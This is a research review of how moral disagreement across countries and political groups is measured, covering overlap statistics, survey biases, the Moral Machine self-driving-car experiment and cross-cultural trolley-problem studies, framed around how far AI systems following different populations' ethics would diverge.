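# How deep measured moral disagreement runs across cultures and political groups

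## What counts as moral disagreement and how its size is measured

Moral disagreement means that people give different answers to the same moral question, whatever the cause. People within a society disagree about abortion, the death penalty and eating meat, and some societies accept customs, such as polygamy, that others condemn. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what such differences imply. Psychologists, political scientists and anthropologists have tried to measure them with invented dilemmas, national surveys, questionnaires, tests of behaviour and written records of particular peoples.

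The size of moral differences now matters in practice because people take advice from AI systems and let them act on their behalf. Suppose that two AI systems each sincerely follow the ethics of a different population, and that both face the same cases, such as a teenager who wants help hiding a relationship from her parents or an employee unsure whether to report a colleague's petty theft. The system divergence is the share of cases in which the two systems would act differently. This comparison is still partly hypothetical. Developers can prompt a model to answer as the people of a given country would, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested four leading models in this way for 13 countries, on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. But a model does not necessarily share the ethics of the country where it was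 made. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese-made models still expressed American values. Any estimate of system divergence therefore has to start from what is known about people.

### Four meanings of depth

A disagreement between two populations might be called deep because many people differ, because their answers are far apart, because the populations favour opposite options, or because no amount of shared information would settle it. Two populations can disagree deeply in one of these senses and hardly at all in another.

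Moral disagreement can be measured by counting how many people differ. If 60% of people in one country and 50% in another approve of divorce, the two sets of answers overlap by 90%. Even if people from the two countries were paired so that as many pairs as possible agreed, one pair in ten would still disagree.

Measuring how far apart two groups' answers are requires a scale with more than two options. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) proposed a simple measure called the absolute effect. It is the gap between the two groups' middle answers as a percentage of the largest gap the scale allows. On a scale from 1 to 6, middle answers half a point apart give an absolute effect of 10%.

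Groups can differ in which option they prefer (direction) or in how much they prefer it (strength). Hanel and his co-authors illustrate the difference with trust in science, which the World Values Survey measured on a ten-point scale in 60 countries. India and Libya were furthest apart, with averages of 6.05 and 8.92. Only 42% of their answers coincided, which is a very large difference by that measure. But the average in all 60 countries was above the midpoint of the scale, so India and Libya differ in strength and not in direction. A system that only had to decide whether to rely on scientific advice might do the same thing in both countries.

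A small difference in opinion can also lead to opposite actions. If 57% of one country and 43% of another answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the two sets of answers overlap by 86%. But two AI systems that each followed the local majority would act in opposite ways every time the case arose. How often systems act differently therefore depends heavily on the service rule, which is the rule a system uses to turn a population's spread of opinion into one action.

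A disagreement is basic if it would remain once the parties agreed on all the relevant facts. If two people disagree about the death penalty only because one believes it deters murder and the other does not, their dispute is about deterrence and is not basic. Some disagreements may be merely apparent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of societies that judge polygamy differently. If each society's judgment implicitly applies only to its own conditions, the judgments do not conflict, and both could follow from principles that everyone accepts. The same entry uses "radical" only for disagreement that would persist in the most favourable circumstances human inquirers could hope for. This test is stricter than agreement on the facts because those circumstances also exclude bias, self-interest and lack of reflection. Philosophers dispute whether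 moral convictions are beliefs or something closer to desires, but they largely agree on which cases count as moral disagreement, so researchers can record survey answers without settling that question.

Whether a moral disagreement is basic or rests on different factual beliefs affects whether AI systems acting for different populations would still disagree. If each system acted on what its population would think if well informed, two systems with the same evidence on deterrence would no longer differ because of beliefs about deterrence. A system that copied its population's stated verdicts would also copy the factual mistakes behind them. No opinion poll can by itself distinguish basic disagreements from those that rest on factual beliefs, and studies that try to do so need designs made for that purpose.

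### Cohen's d, overlap and the between-country share

The most common measure of a gap between two groups is Cohen's d, the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread within them (the standard deviation). If one country averages 5 on a ten-point scale, another averages 6, and the standard deviation within each is 2 points, d is 0.5.

Overlap expresses the same gap as the percentage of the two groups' answers that coincide. When both sets of answers follow the bell-shaped normal curve with equal spread, the formula is

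overlap = 2Φ(−|d|/2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the function that gives the share of a normal curve lying below a given point. The reasoning is short. The two curves cross halfway between the averages, at a distance of d/2 from each. The area they share consists of two equal tails, one from each curve, reaching past the crossing point, and each tail has the area Φ(−|d|/2). A d of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, gives an overlap of about 92%. A medium d of 0.5 gives 80%, and a large one of 0.8 still gives 69%.

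Real answers are often lopsided, especially on acts that nearly everyone condemns. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated pairs of groups with known differences and found that the formula gave biased results when one group's spread was five times the other's. Researchers can instead measure the shared area directly from the data, without assuming the data have a particular shape. The choice seems to matter little for the World Values Survey, where Hanel and colleagues found that the formula and a direct count of common answers differed by 2% on average.

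Cohen's d compares two groups at a time. To compare many countries at once, researchers report the between-country share, or intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the variance between countries divided by the total variance. It ranges from zero, when all countries have the same average, to 100%, when people within each country don't differ at all. In practice, values are close to zero. *What is important in evaluating health care quality?*, a comparison of patients' views in different countries, treats 15% as quite high. *Normative modernization, social integration, and collective wellbeing* reports shares for seven sets of social attitudes and experiences, ranging from 7% for attitudes to work to 13% for views on gender equality.

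A figure like 10% sounds negligible, and it is easy to misread, so it helps to convert it into a gap between two countries. Set the variance within countries to 1. The variance between countries is then r = ICC/(1−ICC). Draw two countries at random, and if country averages are normally distributed, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2r. The average size of a normal variable centred on zero, ignoring its sign, is its standard deviation times √(2/π). Multiplying √(2r) by √(2/π) gives the expected gap:

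d = √(4r/π)

| Between-country share (ICC) | Expected d between two random countries | Overlap at that d | d that one pair in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.31 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 85% | 0.92 |
| 13% | 0.44 | 83% | 1.07 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 71% | 1.81 |

The conversion is consistent with real data. Hanel and his colleagues compared every pair of 60 countries on 22 social and moral variables and found an average d of 0.39 and an average overlap of 84%. The formula converts that d back into an ICC of about 11%, well within the range just given. The assumption of normality is probably less accurate at the extremes. The average gap on trust in science was 0.31, but India and Libya differed by 1.60, a gap the formula predicts would be very rare. Gaps on sexual morality are even larger.

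Ten per cent is also large compared with other ways of grouping people. Answers differ more by country than by age, gender, education or income, both in that study and in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which compared whole distributions of answers, not just averages.

Populations whose answers overlap heavily on any single question can still be easy to tell apart, because small differences add up across many questions. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained a program to guess which of two countries a World Values Survey respondent came from. Using up to 189 questions, it separated Americans from respondents of other countries about 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using ten questions about personal values, it was right 73% of the time for Americans and Japanese and 82% for Japanese and Chinese. A system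 that acts on thousands of questions would therefore have many chances to reveal whose ethics it follows. But the program also relied on answers that were not moral opinions. In half of the American comparisons, the most informative question was about signing a petition.

### What can distort the numbers

All of these measures use people's answers as given. Several things can make a gap between countries look larger or smaller than it is, and their effect varies by type of study.

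Samples are the most familiar problem. Psychology long relied on American undergraduates, whom critics labelled WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), and a study that reaches many countries can still have a narrow sample. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* compared moral judgments across 41 cultures, but its 6,665 participants came from universities, had an average age under 22 and were 63% female. Students in Lagos and Warsaw may well resemble each other more than their compatriots do, in which case such a study understates the gap. Online tests have a similar problem because their participants choose to take them. Leaving out whole societies has also made humanity look more uniform than it is. *Small-scale utilitarianism* put trolley problems, in which one person can be sacrificed to save five, to an indigenous farming population in Nicaragua.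 Acceptance of the sacrifice was higher there than in any population in an earlier large international study. Other researchers had found unusually low acceptance in a small society in Papua, Indonesia, which that study also left out.

Response styles are habits of using an answer scale that are unrelated to the question. Some people favour the end points, some favour the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, illustrate the problem with three fictitious countries and a nine-point scale. People in countries A and B both answer 6, although those in B feel more strongly and merely avoid high numbers. People in country C feel exactly as those in B do but answer 8. The raw scores therefore miss the real difference between A and B and show a false one between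 B and C. The same researchers reanalysed a 45-country finding that self-reported love rises with economic development and then falls at the highest levels. Once they allowed for the tendency of people in some countries to give extreme answers, the curve was no longer distinguishable from a flat line. In *The way we remember and report*, participants from sub-Saharan Africa scored higher than western Europeans on every subscale of a cultural questionnaire, including individualism, which seems to reflect a readiness to agree more than a set of convictions. A forced choice between two options, as in dilemma studies, leaves much less room for such habits.

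Translation can change a question's meaning without anyone noticing. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026), a review of 233 publications, cites the example of "talkative", a harmless marker of sociability in English that can have a negative sense in German, Portuguese or Samoan. Even a faithfully translated item may measure something different in another culture. "Is helpful and not selfish with others" is meant to measure agreeableness, but where a strong social norm demands generosity from everyone, people may report the norm instead. Moral vocabulary seems at least as prone to these problems as personality vocabulary, since local history shapes what words for purity, honour or respect mean.

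Researchers check for some of these faults together by testing measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, use the example of three questions that together measure attitudes to immigration. At the lowest level, called configural, the three questions form a single measure in every country, but this is not enough to compare countries. At the metric level, each question is also equally closely tied to the underlying attitude everywhere, so researchers can compare how the attitude relates to, say, age. At the scalar level, people with the same attitude also give the same answers on average whatever their country, and only then can researchers compare national averages with confidence. Few instruments reach the scalar level, and Sheppard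 and colleagues found none that fully did so across cultures. A scale of moral vitalism, the belief that good and evil are real forces, failed the exact test across 28 cultural groups, though *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* reports that it passed a looser one after the researchers let one question vary.

Researchers dispute how much this matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much of the failure is arithmetic. When a country's average is close to the end of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, and the correlations between questions shift even if everyone understands them alike. They also treat a values index as a combination of its questions, like a cost-of-living index, so the questions need not correlate in the same way everywhere. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement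 Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. For predicting what AI systems would do, the dispute matters mainly for questionnaires that combine answers into a score for "loyalty" or "purity". Verdicts on a single act, such as whether divorce is justifiable, can be compared without assuming an underlying trait. But the usual test requires several questions about the same thing, so it can't detect when translation or response style distorts the answers to a single question.

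The last error is in interpreting the results. Assuming that a pattern among national averages also holds among individuals is the ecological fallacy. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, point to a study in which more religious countries reported lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.50, although more religious individuals tend to be more satisfied. Countries are also not independent cases, because neighbours share a history. When Kuppens and Pollet controlled for world region in another study, the apparent effect of a country's age on its environmental record fell by more than half. A national average is also a poor guide to any one person's views. If two countries are 0.38 standard deviations apart, the typical gap at an ICC of 10%, a random person from the higher-scoring country gives a higher answer than a random person from the other only about 60% of the time,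 so an AI system would have little basis for guessing a user's moral views from nationality alone.

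## The Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is one of the largest studies of moral judgment across countries. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. The study reported 39.61 million choices by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Because participants chose between two options instead of answering on a scale, the results show fairly directly whether countries have opposite preferences or the same preference at different strengths.

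### How the dilemmas worked

The site opened in English in June 2016 and added nine more languages by March 2017. Each dilemma showed two outcomes side by side, one in which the car stayed on course and one in which it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The characters came from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

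The dilemmas varied nine features. Six concerned the characters: whether they were humans or pets, more or fewer in number, young or elderly, higher or lower in social status, fit or large, and female or male. The other three concerned the situation: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group's members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

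Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character features and one that was entirely random. A dilemma about age, for instance, set a younger group against an older group of the same size. A dilemma about numbers set a group against the same group with extra members. The program varied the three features of the situation at random in every dilemma, which produced about 26 million possible combinations. This randomness lets researchers separate the effect of one feature from the effects of the others.

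The participants were volunteers who found the site online. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match the census on age, gender, income and education, and most of the results changed little. But reweighting assumes that, for example, the older women who visited the site think like older women who didn't.

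Awad and colleagues compared only the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. Sample sizes ranged from 101 to 448,125, so some national figures are much less precise than others.

### The average marginal component effect

The main measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much one feature of a character changes the chance of being spared, averaged over all other features. For age it is

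AMCE = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if elderly)

Worldwide, this difference was 0.49, which does not mean that 49% of people favoured the young. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, and only one group survived, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The younger group's chance of being spared was (1 + 0.49)/2, or about 74.5%, and the older group's was about 25.5%. An AMCE of zero would mean an even split, and a negative one would mean that people spared the elderly more often.

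The calculation assumes that earlier dilemmas do not influence later ones and that an outcome's position on the screen does not affect the choice. Awad and colleagues checked both assumptions by recalculating the effects for each of the 13 positions in a session and for each side of the screen. The differences were small, and no preference changed direction.

An average like this can hide how opinion is distributed. If half of all people always spared the young and the other half ignored age, the young would survive in 75% of dilemmas and the AMCE would be 0.50. It would also be 0.50 if everyone spared the young three times out of four. But in the first population, half the people might object to a car that took age into account.

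### Which characters people spared

The strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more lives over fewer and the young over the elderly. The next strongest were for sparing people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fit people and women. The weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course, which had an AMCE of 0.06.

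Some of these preferences conflict with the rules for automated driving that a German government commission proposed in 2017. The commission ranked human life above animal life, as most participants did, but prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age. Participants treated age as one of the three most important considerations. They most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman.

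Awad and colleagues then looked at 492,921 people who answered an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed the probability of any choice by as much as 0.1. Women favoured female characters more than men did, for example, but men favoured them too. The most progressive quarter of respondents and the most conservative quarter leaned the same way on all nine features.

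The political result is weaker evidence of moral agreement than it may seem. Respondents reported their politics after judging the dilemmas, which could have affected how they described themselves. They were also young, educated visitors to a website about driverless cars, so the conservatives among them may not be typical. The dilemmas left out most of the issues that parties fight over. Social status and obeying the law come closest, so the agreement on those two is more interesting than the rest.

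### From 130 countries to three clusters

The best-known result of the experiment is a division of the world into three moral clusters. Awad and colleagues produced it in several steps.

1. They calculated the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries.
2. They standardised each AMCE by subtracting the average of all countries and dividing by the standard deviation between countries. The result, a z-score, shows how far a country is from the average country.
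3. They treated each country's nine z-scores as a position in a nine-dimensional space and measured the straight-line distance between every pair of countries.
4. Starting with each country as its own cluster, they repeatedly merged the two clusters whose union added least to the variation within clusters. This is known as Ward's method.
5. The mergers form a tree, and its three largest branches are the three clusters.

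The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and several places with a history of French rule. Nearly the same clusters appeared when the researchers used only choices made from the pictures, without the written descriptions, so language is unlikely to explain them.

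The clusters also loosely resemble an established map of world cultures based on survey data. When the researchers cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the map's nine cultural groups, the best one-to-one pairing matched 54% of countries, far more than 1,000 random groupings did.

The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster of countries and stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also favoured women, fit people and people of higher status more than the other clusters did, and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters had similar preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who crossed legally.

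### Why standardised scores look like opposition

Standardised scores don't show which option a country prefers. Suppose three countries have AMCEs of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 for sparing the young, meaning that people spared the young in 70%, 75% and 80% of dilemmas. Their z-scores are about −1.2, 0 and +1.2, so a chart puts the first and third countries on opposite sides of zero, as if the first favoured the elderly.

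The experiment's public website uses a different rescaling with a similar effect, scoring the country with the weakest preference 0 and the country with the strongest 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) traces these scores back to the original data. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives, against 0.68 for the United States. But Japan's actual AMCE is 0.374, which means Japanese participants spared the larger group about 69% of the time.

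Standardising also gives every feature equal weight in the clustering. Countries vary widely in how much they favour humans over pets and hardly at all in whether they want the car to stay on course, but a typical difference on either feature counts equally. The clusters therefore reflect some differences that are very small in practice.

The original AMCEs are clearer. The ranges below are approximate because Awad and colleagues published them as plots in their supplement. The age figures and the lowest figure for number come from Ng and Kasneci's checks, and the lowest age figure was worked out from their rescaling. The third column converts each AMCE into the share of choices that went to the favoured side.

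| Preference | Range of country AMCEs | Share of choices | Does any country reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% | No |
| More lives over fewer | 0.37 to 0.6 | 69–80% | No |
| Young over elderly | 0.32 to 0.64 | 66–82% | No |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% | No |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% | No |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% | No |
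| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% | Perhaps a few |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | Possibly |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50–55% | Possibly |

No country reversed any of the stronger preferences. Ng and Kasneci confirmed this for number, age and status, finding positive AMCEs in all 130 countries. For gender, Awad and colleagues write only that participants preferred to spare women in "nearly all countries". The last two preferences are so weak everywhere that a reversal would mean little more than a change from 51% to 49%.

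Even the places that differ most still agree a great deal. On age, the two furthest apart split roughly 66 to 34 and 82 to 18, so their answers overlap by 84%. One of them is Guernsey, a small island whose AMCE of 0.64 may be partly due to chance. With 101 respondents who each judged two age dilemmas, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.06, so the true range is probably narrower than the table shows.

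The same numbers imply that differences between countries account for at most about 3% of the variation in individual choices on age. The share would be that high only if half of all countries were at 66% and the other half at 82%, the most spread-out arrangement the range allows. This figure is not strictly comparable with the roughly 10% found for survey attitudes, because a single choice between two groups also depends on the other details of the dilemma. Still, people in the same country disagreed with each other far more than national averages differed.

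### What predicts a country's choices

The national differences are small but systematic. Awad and colleagues compared them with other facts about each country using Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings that is 1 when the rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

Respondents in more individualistic countries had stronger preferences for sparing humans, larger groups and the young. The measure of individualism was a long-established index based largely on surveys of IBM employees, and its correlations with these preferences across countries were between 0.43 and 0.50. The researchers suggest that the preference for the young is weaker in collectivist cultures because they emphasize respect for older people more.

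Participants in countries with a stronger rule of law were harsher towards people who crossed illegally. A rise of one standard deviation in the World Bank's rule-of-law indicator was associated with an increase of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing those who obeyed the signal. This difference may reflect local conditions rather than a basic moral disagreement. Where drivers and pedestrians routinely ignore signals, crossing on red is weaker evidence of recklessness, and people everywhere might judge it leniently under those conditions.

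In countries with greater economic inequality, participants showed a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status. One possible reason is that unequal societies make unequal treatment seem normal. Another is that the volunteers in these countries were unusually well off, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. The data cannot separate these explanations. The preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women's health and survival compared better with men's.

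The researchers also measured how far each country's nine preferences were from those of the United States. This distance had a correlation of 0.49 with cultural distance from the United States, calculated from answers to the World Values Survey. The correlation is good evidence that responses to the dilemmas partly reflect national culture, even though the samples were unrepresentative. But in a regression covering 65 countries, cultural and geographical distance together accounted for only 18% of the variation in distance from the American preferences.

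### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

The most serious objection to the experiment is that participants could not say the car should ignore age, gender or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this omission produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally.

They tested the idea on 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, chosen to resemble the two national populations. A randomly selected half faced forced choices similar to the original, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7% of the first half chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second half chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other feature they tested except the number of lives.

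A second study, of 843 Americans, replaced the phrase about equal treatment with an instruction to decide who lives and dies without considering personal features. Most still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was legal crossing, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare those who obeyed the law. In a third study, of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred allowing cars that consider only features such as the number of lives to allowing cars that also consider who the people are.

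Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment in which the Moral Machine forces people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but no one would conclude from them that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in *Reply to* that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's main study mentioned killing and the third did not. They pointed out that an equally accurate third option would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. The second study's more neutral wording had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

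They also had unpublished data from sliders that users could set after a session. Each feature had its own slider, with one group at each end and equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position favored one group for species, number, age and legal crossing, but was equal treatment for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians. The slider results clearly contradicted the dilemma results only on status. People had tended to spare executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but on the slider they most often chose to treat the two equally.

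The sliders are imperfect evidence too, because each started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the final answer towards those choices. Still, both sides found substantial support for sparing more lives, and both found that people given the chance mostly want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. They disagree mainly about age.

A later study helps to explain why the answers on age are so unstable. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" does not specify what a car should do. They prefer the term impartiality, which means only that personal characteristics do not influence the decision. An impartial car still needs a rule, which could be to choose at random, alternate between swerving and staying on course, or always stay on course.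 Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara had earlier found that people were less outraged by cars that chose their victims at random than by cars that deliberately targeted a group. Paulo and colleagues suspected that people liked random choice more for its impartiality than for its randomness.

In one study, 102 participants faced dilemmas involving a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each dilemma appeared three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option each time. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Averaged over the three rules, 90% chose impartiality on gender and 74% on status, but only 41% did so on age, where most people chose to save the child.

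In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77% preferred equal treatment on age, compared with 41% in the new one. The new sample was small, and the two studies differed in more than the wording of one option. Still, a preference that drops this much when the question becomes more concrete is probably not a settled conviction. The preference for ignoring gender seems much firmer, because it persisted through every change of wording.

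None of this evidence shows whether the wish for equal treatment varies between cultures. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and the slider results combine users from every country. Two countries could have produced the same results under forced choice even if most people in one wanted cars to ignore status and most people in the other wanted them to favour executives.

### What the dilemmas imply about AI systems

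Suppose two cars serve different countries and each follows its local majority. If a dilemma's two outcomes differ only in the number of lives, in age or in status, the cars would act the same way in any of the 130 countries, at least on the forced-choice data, so system divergence would be zero. It could be above zero for the weakest preferences, where the majority in a few countries may favor the opposite choice.

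Differences in strength begin to matter when two preferences conflict, as when a car must choose between a larger group of elderly people and a smaller group of young people. Ng and Kasneci's scores imply AMCEs of about 0.42 for number and 0.35 for age in China, and about 0.37 and 0.39 in Japan. If people just compared these two weights, the Chinese majority would save the larger group and the Japanese majority the younger one. The Japanese margin is far too small to support a prediction, and people may not combine features so mechanically. But majorities in two countries could still prefer different actions even when they agree on each feature separately and their countries belong to the same cluster. AMCEs average over such conflicts, so finding out whether they do would require going back to the individual dilemmas.

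Systems could also behave differently without any disagreement about whose life matters more. For example, two populations might both want cars to ignore gender, but one population's car always stays on course while the other's chooses at random. The two cars would act differently in half of all cases.

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues that an algorithm is a policy, and that a choice that seems acceptable in one accident may be terrible as a general rule. If every car swerved away from children and towards the elderly, supermarket car parks would be unsafe for old people. Someone who would save the child in a single accident could reasonably reject that rule. This distinction may partly explain the gap between the Moral Machine and its critics, since Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed in general, while Moral Machine participants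 judged one accident at a time. An AI system that sincerely served a population would have to decide which kind of answer to follow, and that decision might affect its behaviour more than which country it served.

Populations with different preferences may also accept the same policy. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, used Moral Machine data to simulate 60 elections in which countries voted on 100 possible policies. In every election, all the countries approved at least one policy. On average, another 27 policies were approved by at least half of the countries but not all of them. The approvals were simulated because the Moral Machine recorded only which of two outcomes people preferred, not which they would tolerate, so it is unknown whether real publics would be as accommodating.

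The experiment is a limited guide to other moral questions because of its subject matter. Researchers now present the same dilemmas to language models, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), but people rarely ask an assistant to choose who dies. Participants knew exactly who everyone was and what would happen to them, and nobody in the car or on the road was a relative or friend. The dilemmas also raised no questions about sexual morality, religion, honesty or obedience to parents. A Japanese and a Brazilian AI system might both swerve to save five people instead of one, yet give a teenager opposite advice about hiding a relationship.

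## Trolley problems, intention judgments and honesty tests across societies

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode, in which visitors faced three older dilemmas known as trolley problems. In each, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a man in blue can save them, but doing so kills one other person. Philosophers invented such cases to work out when it is permissible to kill one person to save several. Researchers have since posed them to people in dozens of countries, in nearly the same words each time. Other teams have used the same approach to compare how societies judge accidents and what people do with a stranger's wallet.

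### Switch, Loop and Footbridge

In the Switch dilemma, the man can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five people, and the boxcar stops short of them only because it hits the one person standing there. In Footbridge, the man is next to a large person on a bridge above the track, and can save the five only by pushing that person into the boxcar's path.

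All three cases involve the same numbers of lives, but they differ in how the death comes about. In Switch it is a side effect, since the five would survive even if the side track were empty. In Footbridge it is the means of saving them, and the man also has to push the victim with his own strength. In Loop the victim's body stops the boxcar, but nobody has to push anyone.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who judged all three cases between June 2017 and March 2019. The site showed pictures of the two possible outcomes with a short text in one of ten languages, and asked what the man should do. The study included only countries with at least 200 participants.

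Support for acting followed the same order across the cases in all 42 countries. On average, 81% of a country's participants wanted the man to act in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. In an earlier project covering 19 countries, support was slightly higher for Loop than for Switch in two countries, but this could easily have been chance because there were typically only 39 answers per dilemma.

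Across countries, the level of acceptance varied much more than the order of the three scenarios. The gap between Switch and Loop was about the same in every country with a large sample. The gap between Loop and Footbridge differed from country to country, and larger samples made the differences clearer, so they are probably real.

Populations can rank the trolley cases identically and still favour opposite actions in Footbridge. Average support for pushing is 51% and varies widely between countries, so the majority almost certainly favours pushing in some countries and opposes it in others. Two AI systems that followed the local majorities in countries with opposite views would disagree about Footbridge, although they would probably agree about Switch.

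It is harder to know which countries belong on which side. Participants in the United States accepted the sacrifice much more often than those in China or Japan, but the United States was near the top of the Western countries, and China and Japan were near the bottom of the Eastern ones. Studies that compare only these countries therefore exaggerate the difference between East and West. Results for Russia also vary between studies. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, found that Russians accepted sacrifice less than Americans, Canadians and Britons did, whereas a larger comparison of Russians and Americans found no such difference. Both of Arutyunova's groups, however, objected more to harm by action than by omission, to harm as a means than as a side effect, and to harm with physical contact than without it.

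The Classic mode's visitors were also an unusual group. Of the roughly 20,000 who completed an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. They leaned left and were not very religious. Young people accept pushing more than older people do, so the average of 51% for Footbridge is probably too high for whole populations.

Small-scale societies don't fall neatly on one side either, as the contrast between Papua and the Nicaraguan farmers in *Small-scale utilitarianism* shows.

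### Relational mobility

Relational mobility is the ease with which people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Awad and colleagues expected it to matter because, in earlier experiments, people who approved of sacrificing one person for several seemed less trustworthy to others and less attractive as partners. Such a reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace, so people there might keep the opinion to themselves or never come to hold it.

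The prediction held in the 23 countries with data. Relational mobility correlated with acceptance of the sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. Among Asian countries, the correlation for Switch was 0.95.

The reported significance levels imply that the last figure comes from only six countries, which drove most of the overall result. The other countries clustered at high mobility and high acceptance. Some other difference among a few Asian societies could therefore explain the pattern. The experiments on trustworthiness had also all taken place in Western societies, so nobody had shown that approving of the sacrifice harms a person's reputation where mobility is low.

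Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act in Switch and Footbridge, and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. In both groups, people rated their own likelihood of acting below the share of others they expected to approve. The gap was wider among the Chinese participants, who were also less likely to act in Switch. Jiang and Harvey conclude that other people's opinions influenced the Chinese participants more. But the result fits that explanation poorly, because people who expect approval should have little reason not to act.

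### Pushing and intending

The order of the three dilemmas does not show why people object in Footbridge. One possible explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm can be acceptable as a side effect of doing good even if it would be wrong as a means. On this view, an army may bomb a weapons factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, but may not bomb civilians to end a war sooner. In 2009 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues found that personal force, meaning physical effort against the victim, also mattered. People objected most when the killer used personal force and the death was the means of saving others.

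Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated Greene's experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Each participant judged one trolley case and one speedboat case with the same structure, rating the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

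The table gives the trolley results. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. Bago and colleagues treated values above 10 as strong evidence of an effect.

| Cluster | Drop in acceptability from personal force (points) | Extra drop from force when the death is the means (points) | Bayes factor for the extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | None | 0.6 |
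| Southern | 1.10 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
| Western | 0.59 | 1.23 | About 150 billion |

Using personal force and using the death as a means each made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters, in both the trolley and speedboat cases. The evidence that the two features reinforced each other was strong only in the West.

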